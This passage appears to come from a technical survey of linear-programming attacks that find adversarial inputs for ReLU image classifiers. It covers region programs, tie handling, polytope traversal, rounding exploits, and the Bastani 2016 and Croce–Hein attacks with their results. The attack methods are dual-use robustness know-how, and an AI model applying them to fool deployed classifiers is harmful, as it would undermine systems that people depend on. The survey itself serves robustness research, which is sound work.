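*On a Frank-Wolfe Approach for Abs-smooth Functions* (2023) relies on the same finiteness for the Active Signature Method, which minimises a piecewise linear function region by region. (Abs-smooth functions consist of smooth operations and absolute values. They include ReLU networks, since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2.)

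If the attacker chooses the states of tied neurons freely, requiring strict improvement prevents cycling. The patterns (on, off, off) and (on, on, off) both reach their minimum of 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), so a rule that flipped neuron 2 in every round would alternate between them forever.

With a fixed rule for ties, the procedure stops much sooner. Suppose that zero counts as on. The new point satisfies the old sign constraints, so every neuron that was on still has a pre-activation of at least zero and stays on. A neuron that was off has a pre-activation of at most zero, and it switches on only if its pre-activation is exactly zero. Neurons can therefore switch on but never off, so the pattern changes at most N times and the procedure solves at most N + 1 programs. If zero counts as off, neurons can only switch off, and the same bound applies. Under either rule, the attack can't enter any region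 that requires a switch in the other direction.

### Where it stops

On the three-neuron network, if a neuron with zero pre-activation counts as off, the activation pattern doesn't change at (0.5, 0.5), so the attack stops there with a margin of 0.5, even though (0.5, 1) is adversarial. Counting such a neuron as on keeps the attack from stopping there, but it also caused the ℓ1 and ℓ2 minimum-norm attacks to miss the closest adversarial inputs.

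Both rules fail on the two-neuron network from *Reluplex*, f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which returns its input. Suppose an attacker starts at x = −1 and wants to raise the output. The first neuron is off and the second is on, so the region is x ≤ 0 and the program's solution is x = 0, where both neurons are tied. If they both count as on, the new constraints are x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. If they both count as off, the constraints are x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible in either case, so the attack stops there, even though the output keeps rising at the same rate for x > 0.

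A stopping point x* is a local minimum exactly when it is optimal in every region that contains it. There are finitely many regions and each is closed, so those that don't contain x* are some positive distance away. The regions that do contain x* therefore cover a small enough ball around it. If x* is optimal in all of these regions, no feasible point in the ball is better. If one of them has a better feasible point y, the segment from x* to y stays inside that region. The objective is convex there, so every point on the segment except x* is better than x*. Some of those points are arbitrarily close to x*, so x* is not a local minimum.

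With k ties, up to 2ᵏ regions can contain the stopping point. Croce and Hein observe that several of a region's constraints typically hold with equality at the solution, so the number of neighbouring regions grows roughly exponentially and checking them all is infeasible.

An efficient general test for whether a point is a local minimum is unlikely to exist, because it would imply P = NP. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, proved that this problem is strongly co-NP-hard for piecewise affine functions, which means that it stays hard even if all the numbers involved are small. For polynomials, the same problem becomes hard only at degree four. Tian and So's functions are written as differences of convex functions or as maxima of minima. Both forms translate efficiently into ReLU networks, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b),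 so the test is no easier for networks.

Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, examined how much a small input dimension d helps when testing whether a point is a local minimum. For a maximum of minima of affine functions described in s bits, enumeration takes time s^O(d). Ye proved that no deterministic algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than d, assuming a similar limit for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph.

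Froese and colleagues based their lower bound for verification on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in 2026 with a faster algorithm for satisfiability. Their argument therefore no longer establishes the bound. Ye's assumption is weaker than the hypothesis, and the refutation does not affect it.

Even a true local minimum can be a poor result, because none of these guarantees bounds the distance to the global optimum. Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and the margin

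m(x) = 1 + max(0, x) − K·max(0, x − 0.5)

From x = 0.2, the first program leads to x = 0, where the margin is 1. This is a local minimum because the margin is constant to the left and rises to the right. At x = 1 the margin is 2 − K/2, which is −3 for K = 10 and falls without limit as K grows. The attacker needs a convex relaxation or an exact method to find out how much lower the global minimum might be.

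### Getting past ties and infeasible programs

The first program in a minimum-norm attack can be infeasible, which leaves the attacker with no new point at which to compute an activation pattern. This happened from (0, 0) on the three-neuron network, where the margin never falls below 0.5 in the first region. Croce and Hein note that the program is typically solvable for at least one competing class, but this isn't guaranteed.

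If the starting point is feasible, all later programs are feasible too. The attacker can take a feasible point from another attack, use an image of another class, or run the fixed-budget version first. The example started from the fixed-budget result, (0.5, 1). The drawback is that the starting point largely determines which part of the class boundary the attack explores.

One remedy for ties is to change one neuron's state at a time. At (0.5, 0.5), the attacker keeps (on, off, off) as the base pattern and tries the two patterns that differ from it in one tied neuron. Switching neuron 2 on gives (on, on, off), where the minimum is still 0.5, but switching neuron 3 on gives (on, off, on), where the minimum is −0.5, at (0.5, 1). With k ties, the attacker solves at most k programs. This doesn't help on the *Reluplex* network because both neurons have to switch together. Changing either one alone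 leaves a region containing only the point x = 0.

| Treatment of k ties | Further programs, at most | Is the stopping point a local minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always on or always off) | 1 | Not necessarily |
| Change one neuron at a time | k | If the tied walls are independent |
| Try every compatible pattern | 2ᵏ − 1 | Yes |

Croce and Hein instead sample nearby regions at random, which fixes the number of programs to solve but loses the guarantee.

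### A simplex method that crosses regions

The condition that the walls be independent comes from *Deep ReLU Programming*, in which Hinz and van de Geer extend the simplex method to ReLU networks. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving along the edges of the feasible polyhedron from corner to corner. In the extended version, each wall corresponds to a neuron, and the method can cross it into the next region.

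A vertex is a point where moving both ways along any line through it changes the sign of some neuron's pre-activation. It is regular if the normal vectors of the tied neurons' walls are linearly independent under every compatible pattern. With d inputs, a regular vertex has exactly d tied neurons, and 2ᵈ regions meet there.

Testing for a local minimum still takes only 2d inner products. Each tied neuron has two directions, called axes, along which its pre-activation becomes positive or negative while those of the other tied neurons stay at zero. Counting a neuron at zero as on or off makes no difference, so all 2ᵈ regions share the same 2d axes. Within each region, the network is affine and any direction away from the vertex is a non-negative combination of d of these axes. The output can therefore fall in some direction only if it falls along one of the axes.

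At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the margin's slopes along the four axis directions are 2 towards larger x₁, 1 towards smaller x₁, −2 towards larger x₂ and 1 towards smaller x₂. The point isn't a local minimum because the slope towards larger x₂ is negative.

The algorithm itself works as follows:

1. From a starting point inside a region, move against the gradient until a neuron reaches zero. Keep that neuron at zero, adjust the direction accordingly, and continue until d neurons are tied. The point is now a vertex.
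2. Among the current region's d axes, choose the one most closely aligned with the downhill direction.
3. If the output falls along it, follow the axis until another neuron reaches zero, and flip that neuron's state to enter the next region.
4. If it doesn't fall along any of the d axes, flip the tied neurons one after another and check the new axis each time. If none of the d flips helps, the vertex is a local minimum.

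The method has no separate constraints, but extra neurons can represent them. With α above 2, adding α·max(0, x₂ − 1) to the example's margin ensures that leaving the box at the top no longer lowers the margin. Similar terms cover the other sides. From (0, 0), the algorithm first reaches (0.5, 0.5). Moving along either axis of the region (on, off, off) doesn't lower the margin, nor does moving along the new axis after neuron 2 flips. After neuron 3 flips, the axis towards larger x₂ leads to (0.5, 1), where all four slopes are positive and the algorithm stops.

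The output falls at every step, so the number of steps is finite, but it can be exponential in the worst case, as with the simplex method. Each step takes time proportional to the number of weights plus d². For an image with 784 pixels, d² is about 615,000. Hinz and van de Geer's implementation recomputes a matrix inverse at every step for numerical stability, which raises the d² term to d³, or about 480 million.

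In one test, the algorithm took 18 iterations to find a local minimum of a random network with one input and seven hidden layers. Hinz and van de Geer say it isn't immediately clear why anyone would minimise a network over its input, which is what an adversarial attack does. They apply the algorithm to regression and to training a network's first layer.

Regularity holds with probability one if the biases are drawn independently from continuous distributions. It fails for the *Reluplex* network, which has two ties at x = 0 but only one input dimension. *How Stringent is the Linear Independence Kink Qualification in Abs-Smooth Optimization?* (2024) concerns a similar condition for abs-smooth functions, under which local optima satisfy equations and inequalities like those in smooth constrained optimisation. Neither condition contradicts Tian and So's hardness result. Since the test is fast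 at regular vertices, the hard cases must have dependent walls.

### Visiting every region

Polytope traversal visits all the regions within the budget, without requiring each step to improve on the last. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) uses breadth-first search. The search takes a region from a queue, flips each neuron's state in turn, and solves a linear program to check whether the resulting region contains any point within the budget. If the region contains such a point and is new, the search adds it to the queue. The attacker solves the region program in every region and keeps the best solution, which is the global optimum.

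Xu and colleagues prove that the search misses no region. For one hidden layer, this is because a straight line between interior points of two regions crosses each neuron's wall at most once, so it flips only the neurons on which the two patterns differ. If the line crosses two walls at the same point, moving one end slightly normally separates the crossings. If the walls coincide, as in the *Reluplex* network, the pattern in between still contains the wall itself, and the search passes through it. In deeper networks, the later layers' walls depend on the earlier layers' states, so the search goes through the first layer's regions and, within each, through the next layer's regions.

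The search never flips stable neurons, whose state is the same throughout the budget region. This lowers the worst case from 2ᴺ patterns to 2ᴷ, where K is the number of remaining neurons. For a minimum-norm attack, the search region also shrinks each time the search finds a closer adversarial input.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues ran the search for 50 test images on a small MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, they found adversarial inputs for 11 images. With a budget of 0.05, many images had an adversarial input in their own linear region, so the first region program would have been enough. For some others, the search went through more than 10,000 regions before it found one.

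A minimum-norm attack needs to search only the regions that the class boundary crosses. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) enumerate the regions crossed by the zero level of a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their algorithm finds one such region and spreads to neighbouring regions that the level also crosses, treating a neuron with zero pre-activation as both on and off. Applied to the margin, the same search would follow a connected piece of the class boundary, but it could miss a closer adversarial input on a separate piece. The number of regions can still be exponential.

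### Solver tolerance and rounding

Tian and So point out that finite precision makes it almost impossible for a computer to land exactly on a kink in a function. They therefore also give an algorithm that tests whether there is an approximately stationary point within a small distance of the current one. Being approximately stationary is a weaker property than being a local minimum.

In the attack, rounding errors therefore determine which tied neurons count as on. This can help because it lets neurons switch in both directions. But the solution may lie slightly outside its region, the next optimum may be slightly worse, and activation patterns can recur. To guarantee that the attack stops, the attacker can continue only while each step lowers the objective by at least a fixed amount η, chosen to be larger than the solver's error. The number of improving steps is then at most the largest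 possible improvement divided by η. In the example, with η = 0.01, lowering the margin from 1.5 to −0.5 takes at most 200 steps.

Hinz and van de Geer store the pattern and the list of tied neurons separately from the position. Their algorithm ignores apparent sign changes in the listed neurons. It can also move the position back to the exact vertex by solving the linear equations that set those neurons' pre-activations to zero, which doesn't raise the order of the computation per step.

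Rounding matters most at the class boundary, where a minimum-norm solution gives two classes equal scores and the label depends on the last digits. Requiring a slightly negative margin usually solves this, but no single margin is safe for every network. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, demonstrated this for robustness certificates, which give a radius within which the label can't change. Their attack uses the affine map of the current linear region to find a direction towards the boundary, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values just inside the certified radius.

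With the perturbation's size measured in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the attack succeeded against more than half of the certificates for random linear classifiers and up to 15% of those for an MNIST network. The errors it exploited ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the data and the model. It could still succeed when the certified radius was reduced by 0.1.

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every operation and rounds them outwards. An attacker can use these bounds to check a candidate input, which is adversarial in exact arithmetic if the upper bound on the perturbation's norm is within the budget and the upper bound on the margin is negative. To check that the input also fools a deployed classifier, the attacker must run it through that classifier at the precision the classifier uses.

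## One linear program around the original input, by Bastani and colleagues in 2016

The attack that Bastani and colleagues published in 2016 appears to be the earliest of this kind. It is one step of the sequential procedure. The attacker takes the activation pattern of the original input and solves the minimum-norm region program for the ℓ∞ norm.

Bastani and colleagues were mainly interested in measuring robustness. Researchers at the time often trained a network on adversarial inputs from one algorithm and tested it with the same algorithm. A network can pass such a test by learning that algorithm's adversarial inputs while staying just as vulnerable to others. Bastani and colleagues therefore tried to directly estimate the distance from an input x to the nearest adversarial input, which they called the pointwise robustness, ρ(x).

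### The encoding

The exact formulation resembles the mixed-integer program, but each ReLU contributes a disjunction (a condition with two alternatives) instead of a binary variable:

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z)

Further inequalities require the target class to have the highest score.

Bastani and colleagues run the original input, which they call the seed, through the network and keep only the alternative that it satisfies at each ReLU. This is the convex restriction described earlier. Max pooling, which outputs the largest number in a group, works in the same way: the seed determines which number is the largest, and the program requires it to remain so. (The paper's formula for the restricted ReLU has the two outputs swapped. A reviewer who assessed the paper by Bastani and colleagues for the NIPS conference noticed that something was switched.)

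The target is the class with the second-highest score at the seed, so the attacker solves only one program. This class isn't always the easiest to reach, because a class with a lower score may gain on the correct one faster. The program may also have no solution for the second-ranked class even if it has one for another class.

The estimate of ρ(x) can therefore be too high, because the program considers only one region and one class. Apart from rounding, it can't be too low, because restricting a minimization can't lower its minimum.

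### Adding constraints only when needed

Most of the sign constraints in a region program have no effect on the solution. In the paper's example network with eight hidden neurons, six of the eight constraints are redundant. The solver therefore starts with only the equations, adds any inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again, repeating until none are violated. The final solution is optimal for the full program because leaving constraints out cannot raise the minimum. In the worst case, the solver adds every constraint.

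A variant of the three-neuron network shows how this works. Let the second pre-activation be z₂ = x₁ − 0.3 and the correct class's score be f_c = 1.2 + 3h₂, with everything else as before. At (0, 0) the pattern is still (on, off, off), and the margin in this region is 0.7 − x₁ − x₂. Without any sign constraints, the nearest point with a margin of zero is (0.35, 0.35). This point violates x₁ ≤ 0.3, so the solver adds that constraint and finds (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.4. The other two neurons have the right signs there, so the solver never adds their constraints.

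On the MNIST network, the attack took about 1.5 seconds per image with this method and more than two minutes without it. Bastani and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude speed-up, although the times differ by a factor of at least 80.

### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

The paper summarises a network's robustness with two numbers, both of which depend on a threshold ε:

adversarial frequency = the probability that ρ(x) ≤ ε

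adversarial severity = the average of ρ(x) over the inputs with ρ(x) ≤ ε

Frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial input within ε. Severity is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest adversarial input, so a smaller value is worse. In the experiments, ε is 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One reviewer objected that Bastani and colleagues still used their own algorithm to measure robustness, and asked why finding more adversarial inputs made their estimates less biased. An attack can't find more vulnerable test images than there are, so when two attacks give different estimates of frequency, the higher one is closer to the true value.

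Severity is harder to interpret. Suppose two images have adversarial inputs at distances of 5 and 15, and further training pushes the second distance above the threshold ε = 20. The network is now more robust, but its severity has fallen from 10 to 5, which counts as worse. Another reviewer raised a similar concern and suggested averaging over all images, with zero for those beyond the threshold. Here that average also falls, from 10 to 2.5. Averaging the smaller of ρ(x) and ε would avoid the problem, because the result rises from 10 to 12.5.

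### Results on MNIST

The main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ReLUs in place of its original sigmoid activations. Bastani and colleagues compared their linear program with the L-BFGS attack from the paper that first reported adversarial inputs for neural networks. The L-BFGS attack minimises the loss for the target label plus a constant times the size of the perturbation, and searches for the best constant. Both attacks targeted the class the network ranked second, and they took about the same time.

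The linear program found an adversarial input within the threshold for 7.15% of the 10,000 test images, and L-BFGS for 1.32%. The fast gradient sign method, with its step set to 20, succeeded on one image. Another reviewer complained that the paper did not check whether the L-BFGS baseline worked as its inventors intended, so the gap between the two attacks may be partly due to how L-BFGS was implemented.

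Bastani and colleagues then fine-tuned LeNet against each attack. In each round, they computed adversarial inputs for the training images, added them to the training set, and continued training at a lower learning rate. The table gives frequency in per cent and severity in pixel levels.

| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
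|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32 | 7.15 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned with L-BFGS, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02 | 6.89 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Tuned with L-BFGS, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99 | 6.97 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned with linear program, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18 | 5.40 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Tuned with linear program, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12 | 5.03 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

After two rounds with L-BFGS, the frequency measured by L-BFGS was a quarter lower, but the linear program found almost as many vulnerable images as before. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this network had overfitted to L-BFGS. The effect was weaker after two rounds with the linear program, which lowered the frequency measured by the linear program by 30% and the frequency measured by L-BFGS by 15%.

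Bastani and colleagues also required different score margins when generating the two kinds of training data. Rounding to MNIST's whole-number pixel values often undoes an adversarial perturbation if the target label's score leads only slightly, so for fine-tuning they required a lead of 3.0 in the linear program. They required only 0.15 in L-BFGS, which found far fewer adversarial inputs when the required lead was larger. This difference may explain part of the linear program's advantage as a source of training data.

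The last column of the table shows the problem with severity as a measure. Tuning with the linear program made adversarial inputs rarer, yet severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7, which is nominally a deterioration. The average of min(ρ(x), 20), calculated from the table's figures, rose slightly from 19.46 to 19.58.

### A 23-layer network on CIFAR-10

The larger experiment used a 23-layer "network in network" that correctly classified 91.31% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. One linear program took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor.

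The attack found adversarial inputs within the threshold for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of 2.82 pixel levels. After one round of fine-tuning, it still found them for 59.6% of the images, while the average distance rose to 3.88 and test accuracy fell to 90.35%. The paper doesn't compare the linear program with L-BFGS on this network.

### Does the nearest adversarial input share the original's region?

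Bastani and colleagues justified their choice of region with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial inputs. If these inputs exist because networks are so linear, the region where the network is exactly linear is a natural place to search for them. Two of the paper's reviewers doubted this. One pointed out that closer adversarial inputs could lie outside the region, and the other noted that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger area than this region.

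Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give a condition under which the nearest adversarial input is certain to lie in the original's region. It compares two distances:

d_B = the smallest |zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ over all hidden neurons i

d_D = the smallest |m_t(x)| / ‖∇m_t(x)‖ over all competing classes t

Here d_B is the distance to the region's nearest wall, and d_D is the distance to the nearest class boundary according to the region's affine map. The norm in the denominators is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations and ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations. If d_D ≤ d_B, the affine map is valid all the way to the class boundary, and d_D is the true minimum distance. Otherwise, d_B is only a lower bound on the true minimum distance.

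Croce and colleagues tested this condition for the ℓ2 norm on three image datasets and found that it rarely held for networks with ordinary training. With one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, it held for 0.02% of test images on MNIST, 0.37% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 1.12% on German traffic signs. The highest figure was 0.14% with ten hidden layers and zero with a convolutional network.

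These percentages can greatly understate how often the region contains the nearest adversarial input. In the modified three-neuron network, the nearest wall, neuron 1's, is 0.25 away and d_D is 0.35, so the condition fails. Yet the nearest point on the entire class boundary, (0.3, 0.4), is in the original's region. Neuron 1's wall lies in the opposite direction, so it doesn't separate the original from this point. An image has hundreds of dimensions, so its region can have one wall very close and still extend far in other directions.

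The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with this, since the linear program found an adversarial input in the original input's region for most images. Croce and Hein report that the first region sometimes contains the optimal adversarial input. Neither result shows how often the first region contains the optimum on a large network.

One region often seems to be too small. Croce and colleagues also attacked ordinary MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, combining several methods, including an exact solver with a time limit. On the first 1,000 test images, a fully connected network failed on 93.0% and a convolutional one on 74.0%, including images they misclassified without an attack. The linear program's 7.15% on LeNet is far lower. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the budget was about 28% larger than Bastani and colleagues' threshold, but these differences may not account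 for a tenfold gap.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the shared-region assumption by computing every linear piece of the network along the straight line between an image and its adversarial version from the fast gradient sign method. Each first-layer pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at the two ends determine where it reaches zero. These points cut the line into pieces, and the same calculation works for the next layer within each piece. For a fixed number of layers, the method takes polynomial time in the worst case because the input has only one dimension.

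Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, whereas the linear explanation in its strict form would put both in the same piece. The networks were also less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random direction. The median number of pieces per unit of length was 1.36 times as high on an MNIST network with ordinary training and 1.78 times as high on CIFAR-10.

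Sotoudeh and Thakur checked how much the network's slope varied between pieces, because having many small pieces would matter little if the slopes were nearly the same. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line, and the average error was more than 250%. The network was therefore not approximately linear over that distance, which also answers the reviewer's suggestion for these networks and directions.

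The measurement is a limited test of the linear program, because the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to stay in the region or to find the nearest adversarial input. A line in its direction can leave the region almost immediately, even if the region contains an adversarial input elsewhere. The results do show that attacks can succeed far outside the region, where a single linear program doesn't search. If that program has no solution, or only a distant one, the attacker has learned very little about the network's robustness. Later methods therefore search other regions too.

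How much a single region covers also depends on training. Sotoudeh and Thakur found about a third as many pieces in the gradient-sign direction on networks trained with DiffAI, a method that optimises provable robustness bounds. PGD training had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10 and slightly increased the number on MNIST. Croce and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on nearby region and class boundaries. For the network with one hidden layer, this raised the share of traffic-sign images that met their condition from 1.12% to over 99%, so one region is nearly always enough to find the true minimum on such a network.

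Regions near the data can grow without any such penalty. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tracks local complexity, the density of region boundaries around data points, during training. After the network has learned to generalise, the boundaries move away from the data and accuracy under attack rises. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves a bound relating a similar measure to the network's total variation, or how much its output changes across the input space, and presents this as a possible way to explain robustness.

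This dependence on training complicates comparisons between networks. If fine-tuning moved a boundary between linear regions so that it separated an image from its nearest adversarial input, the linear program could miss that input. The measured adversarial frequency could then fall even though the network was no more robust. This effect could account for part of the 30% reduction on LeNet. The smaller reduction measured with L-BFGS, which can cross these boundaries, is better evidence that the network itself had improved.

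## Sampling regions around the best attack so far, by Croce, Hein and Rauber in 2018 and 2019

Moving from the original input's region into a neighboring one rarely works, because a solution usually lies on so many walls that the attacker can't check all the regions that meet there. In 2018, Croce and Hein added that even an attacker who checked them all might find only longer perturbations.

Their attack instead picks a random point near the best adversarial input found so far and solves the region program for that point's activation pattern. The random point doesn't need to be adversarial or close to the original image, because it only selects a region and the program finds the best input anywhere in that region. Ties are no longer a problem, because a random point almost never has one.

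Sampling helps on the three-neuron network. With the ℓ2 norm, the rule that counts ties as on got stuck at (0.5, 0.75), where neuron 2 is tied. About half of all short random steps from this point reduce x₁, which switches neuron 2 off. Solving the program for that region, (on, off, on), gives the closer input (0.4, 0.8), which is the minimum over the whole box.

### The 2018 algorithm

The search needs an adversarial input to start from, and Croce and Hein take it from DeepFool. DeepFool's result usually lies beyond the class boundary, so they do a binary search on the line between it and the original image to find where the label changes. If DeepFool fails, they search the line from the original to the all-zero image. The attack then works as follows:

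1. Solve the ℓ2 minimum-norm program in the original image's region. Compare the result with the starting perturbation and keep the shorter one as the current best, with length u.
2. Make a list of ten copies of the current best.
3. Explore: draw ten random points around each input on the list and solve the program in each point's region. If a result is shorter than the longest perturbation on the list and less than 1.5 times as long as the current best, it replaces that longest one. Do this five times.
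4. Search locally: draw ten random points around the current best only, and treat the results in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been three rounds. The random points lie within a distance of u in the first round, u/2 in the second and u/3 in the third.

This gives at most 1 + (10·5 + 1)·10·3 = 1,531 regions per image, and the attack skips any it has already checked. The list lets the search continue from several slightly worse inputs, so it does not depend on one part of the class boundary.

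The random points are uniform in direction and distance, but not in volume. In a ball with 784 dimensions, over 99.9% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius, so points drawn uniformly by volume would almost all lie near the surface. Random sampling also favours large regions, which Croce and Hein consider an advantage because each program then covers more of the input space.

### How close the 2018 attack came to the optimum

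For very small networks, the mixed-integer program gives the true minimum. Croce and Hein trained one MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and another with hidden layers of 50 and 15 neurons. Their attack found the optimal perturbation for all of the first 50 test images on both networks. The table shows how much longer the other attacks' perturbations were than the optimum.

| Attack | One hidden layer: average | One hidden layer: worst image | Two hidden layers: average | Two hidden layers: worst image |
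|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.7% | 45% | 6.9% | 45% |
| L-BFGS | 27.5% | 129% | 1.8% | 35% |
| DeepFool | 12.3% | 61% | 14.3% | 60% |

On the network with one hidden layer, Carlini–Wagner was close to the optimum on about 70% of the images and clearly worse on the rest. The region attack took about two seconds per image on that network and less than half a second on the other. The exact method took more than 1,000 seconds, but Croce and Hein used their own reimplementation and warn that it may be slow.

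The main experiment had no exact solutions to compare with. It covered 18 fully connected networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, trained on MNIST, German traffic signs or CIFAR-10. Half were trained normally and half adversarially, with an ℓ2 version of PGD. The ratios in the next table are the length of Carlini–Wagner's perturbation divided by that of the region attack, averaged over the images, so values above 1 favour the region attack. The percentages are the share of images on which the region attack's perturbation was shorter.

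| Dataset and hidden layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 1.029 (94.4%) | 1.066 (83.3%) |
| MNIST, 5 | 1.021 (89.3%) | 1.013 (75.1%) |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.989 (47.8%) | 0.997 (67.7%) |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 1.064 (91.0%) | 1.065 (94.5%) |
| Traffic signs, 5 | 1.034 (79.7%) | 1.036 (80.1%) |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 1.023 (76.6%) | 1.016 (68.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 1.090 (98.3%) | 1.080 (99.9%) |
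| CIFAR-10, 5 | 1.082 (96.0%) | 1.065 (94.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 1.073 (86.4%) | 1.079 (86.4%) |

The region attack had the better average on 16 of the 18 networks. Both exceptions were MNIST networks with ten hidden layers. On the one with adversarial training, Carlini–Wagner found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images, and the average excludes those images. Croce and Hein therefore count only the network with ordinary training as a loss for the region attack. The region attack targeted every class on networks with one hidden layer, but only the class of its starting point on deeper networks, which put it at a disadvantage there.

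Even on networks where the region attack did better on average, it sometimes missed much shorter perturbations. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, one of Carlini–Wagner's perturbations was less than half as long as the region attack's. On the one with ten hidden layers, the region attack's perturbation was 3.7 times as long as Carlini–Wagner's in the worst case.

To see whether more searching would help, Croce and Hein took the 79 images on which Carlini–Wagner had done at least 5% better on the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer. They ran the region attack seven times in a row, starting each run from the previous result. The average ratio rose from 0.865 after the first run to 0.905 after the second and 0.930 after the seventh. By then the region attack had tried about 10,000 random points per image and found a shorter perturbation than Carlini–Wagner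 for 24 of the 79 images.

### A more focused search in 2019

The 2018 attack ran the commercial solver Gurobi on CPUs and could handle only fully connected networks with about 10,000 neurons. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) redesigned the search and the solver. They also extended the attack to convolutional and residual networks, and to batch normalisation and pooling layers.

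The new version doesn't need DeepFool. It ranks the competing classes by their scores at the original image. For each of the top few classes, it finds the closest training image that the network correctly assigns to that class. A binary search between this image and the original gives a starting point on the class boundary. The attack searches separately from each starting point, using five per image on MNIST, 15 on traffic signs and three on CIFAR-10. Each search covers up to 400 or 500 regions.

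The exploration list is gone, and every random point now lies near the current best input y. The sampling favours the side of y that faces the original image x. Let v be the unit vector from y towards x, and p a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The authors' released code, *linear region attack*, draws an angle θ uniformly between 0 and π and moves from y in the direction

sin θ · v + cos θ · p

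With probability 0.2, it reverses the sign of θ, so the step leads away from x. The step length is u·Xᵞ, where X is uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is 6 or 9. Half of all steps are therefore shorter than u/64 for γ = 6, or u/512 for γ = 9.

In high dimensions, this differs a lot from choosing a direction uniformly. A uniformly random unit vector in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, with a typical component of 1/28 along it. Under the new rule, the average size of that component is 2/π (about 0.64). The effect is modest in the three-neuron example, which has only two dimensions, where the chance that a short step from (0.5, 0.75) lands in the better region rises from 50% to about 61%.

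Points on the far side of y are further from x, but they are still worth sampling because the regions that contain them may also extend closer to x. Croce and colleagues tried several probabilities for sampling the near side and chose 0.8, although the final results were almost the same for all of them. A stronger bias towards the near side mainly made the search faster. The step length mattered more. On MNIST, γ = 1 gave much longer perturbations than values from 3 to 9, which gave perturbations of similar length.

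To avoid repeated work, the attack described in the 2019 paper stores the activation pattern of every region it has visited and compares each new point's pattern with the stored ones before solving anything. The released code leaves out this check.

### Solving the dual problem

Most of the attack's running time goes into solving the quadratic programs. Collect the sign constraints of a region and the condition on the margin in one system Az ≤ b, with a row for each hidden neuron and one for the margin. The program for one competing class is then

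minimise ½‖z − x‖₂² subject to Az ≤ b and z ∈ [0,1]ᵈ

The attack doesn't need the exact solution if it is longer than the current best perturbation. It only needs to know that this is the case, and a lower bound on the program's optimal value is enough for that. To get one, give each row of the system a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0, which acts as a price for violating that constraint, and define

q(μ) = the minimum over z ∈ [0,1]ᵈ of ½‖z − x‖₂² + μᵀ(Az − b)

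If z satisfies the constraints, every entry of Az − b is zero or negative, so the added term is at most zero. Therefore, q(μ) can't exceed the program's optimal value for any choice of multipliers. The dual problem is to maximise q over all μ ≥ 0. If the program has a solution, the maximum of q equals the program's optimal value.

The minimum in the definition of q is easy to compute, because it separates into one parabola for each pixel. The solution is

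z(μ) = x − Aᵀμ, with each entry clipped to the range from 0 to 1

Croce and colleagues express the clipping with two more sets of multipliers, α = max(0, x − Aᵀμ − 1) and β = max(0, Aᵀμ − x), which gives z = x − Aᵀμ − α + β.

The gradient of q is Az(μ) − b, the amount by which z(μ) violates each constraint. A gradient step is therefore

μ ← max(0, μ + (Az(μ) − b)/L)

and it raises the price of violated constraints and lowers the price of those with room to spare. L is an estimate of the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ, which determines how long the steps can safely be. The solver gets it by multiplying a vector by AᵀA 20 times and measuring how much the vector grows. It also uses Nesterov's acceleration, which after each step moves μ a little further in the direction of its last change.

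The solver stops as soon as q(μ) exceeds ½u², where u is the length of the best perturbation so far, because the region then can't contain a shorter one. The same test stops the solver in regions that the class boundary doesn't cross, since q has no upper limit when a program has no solution.

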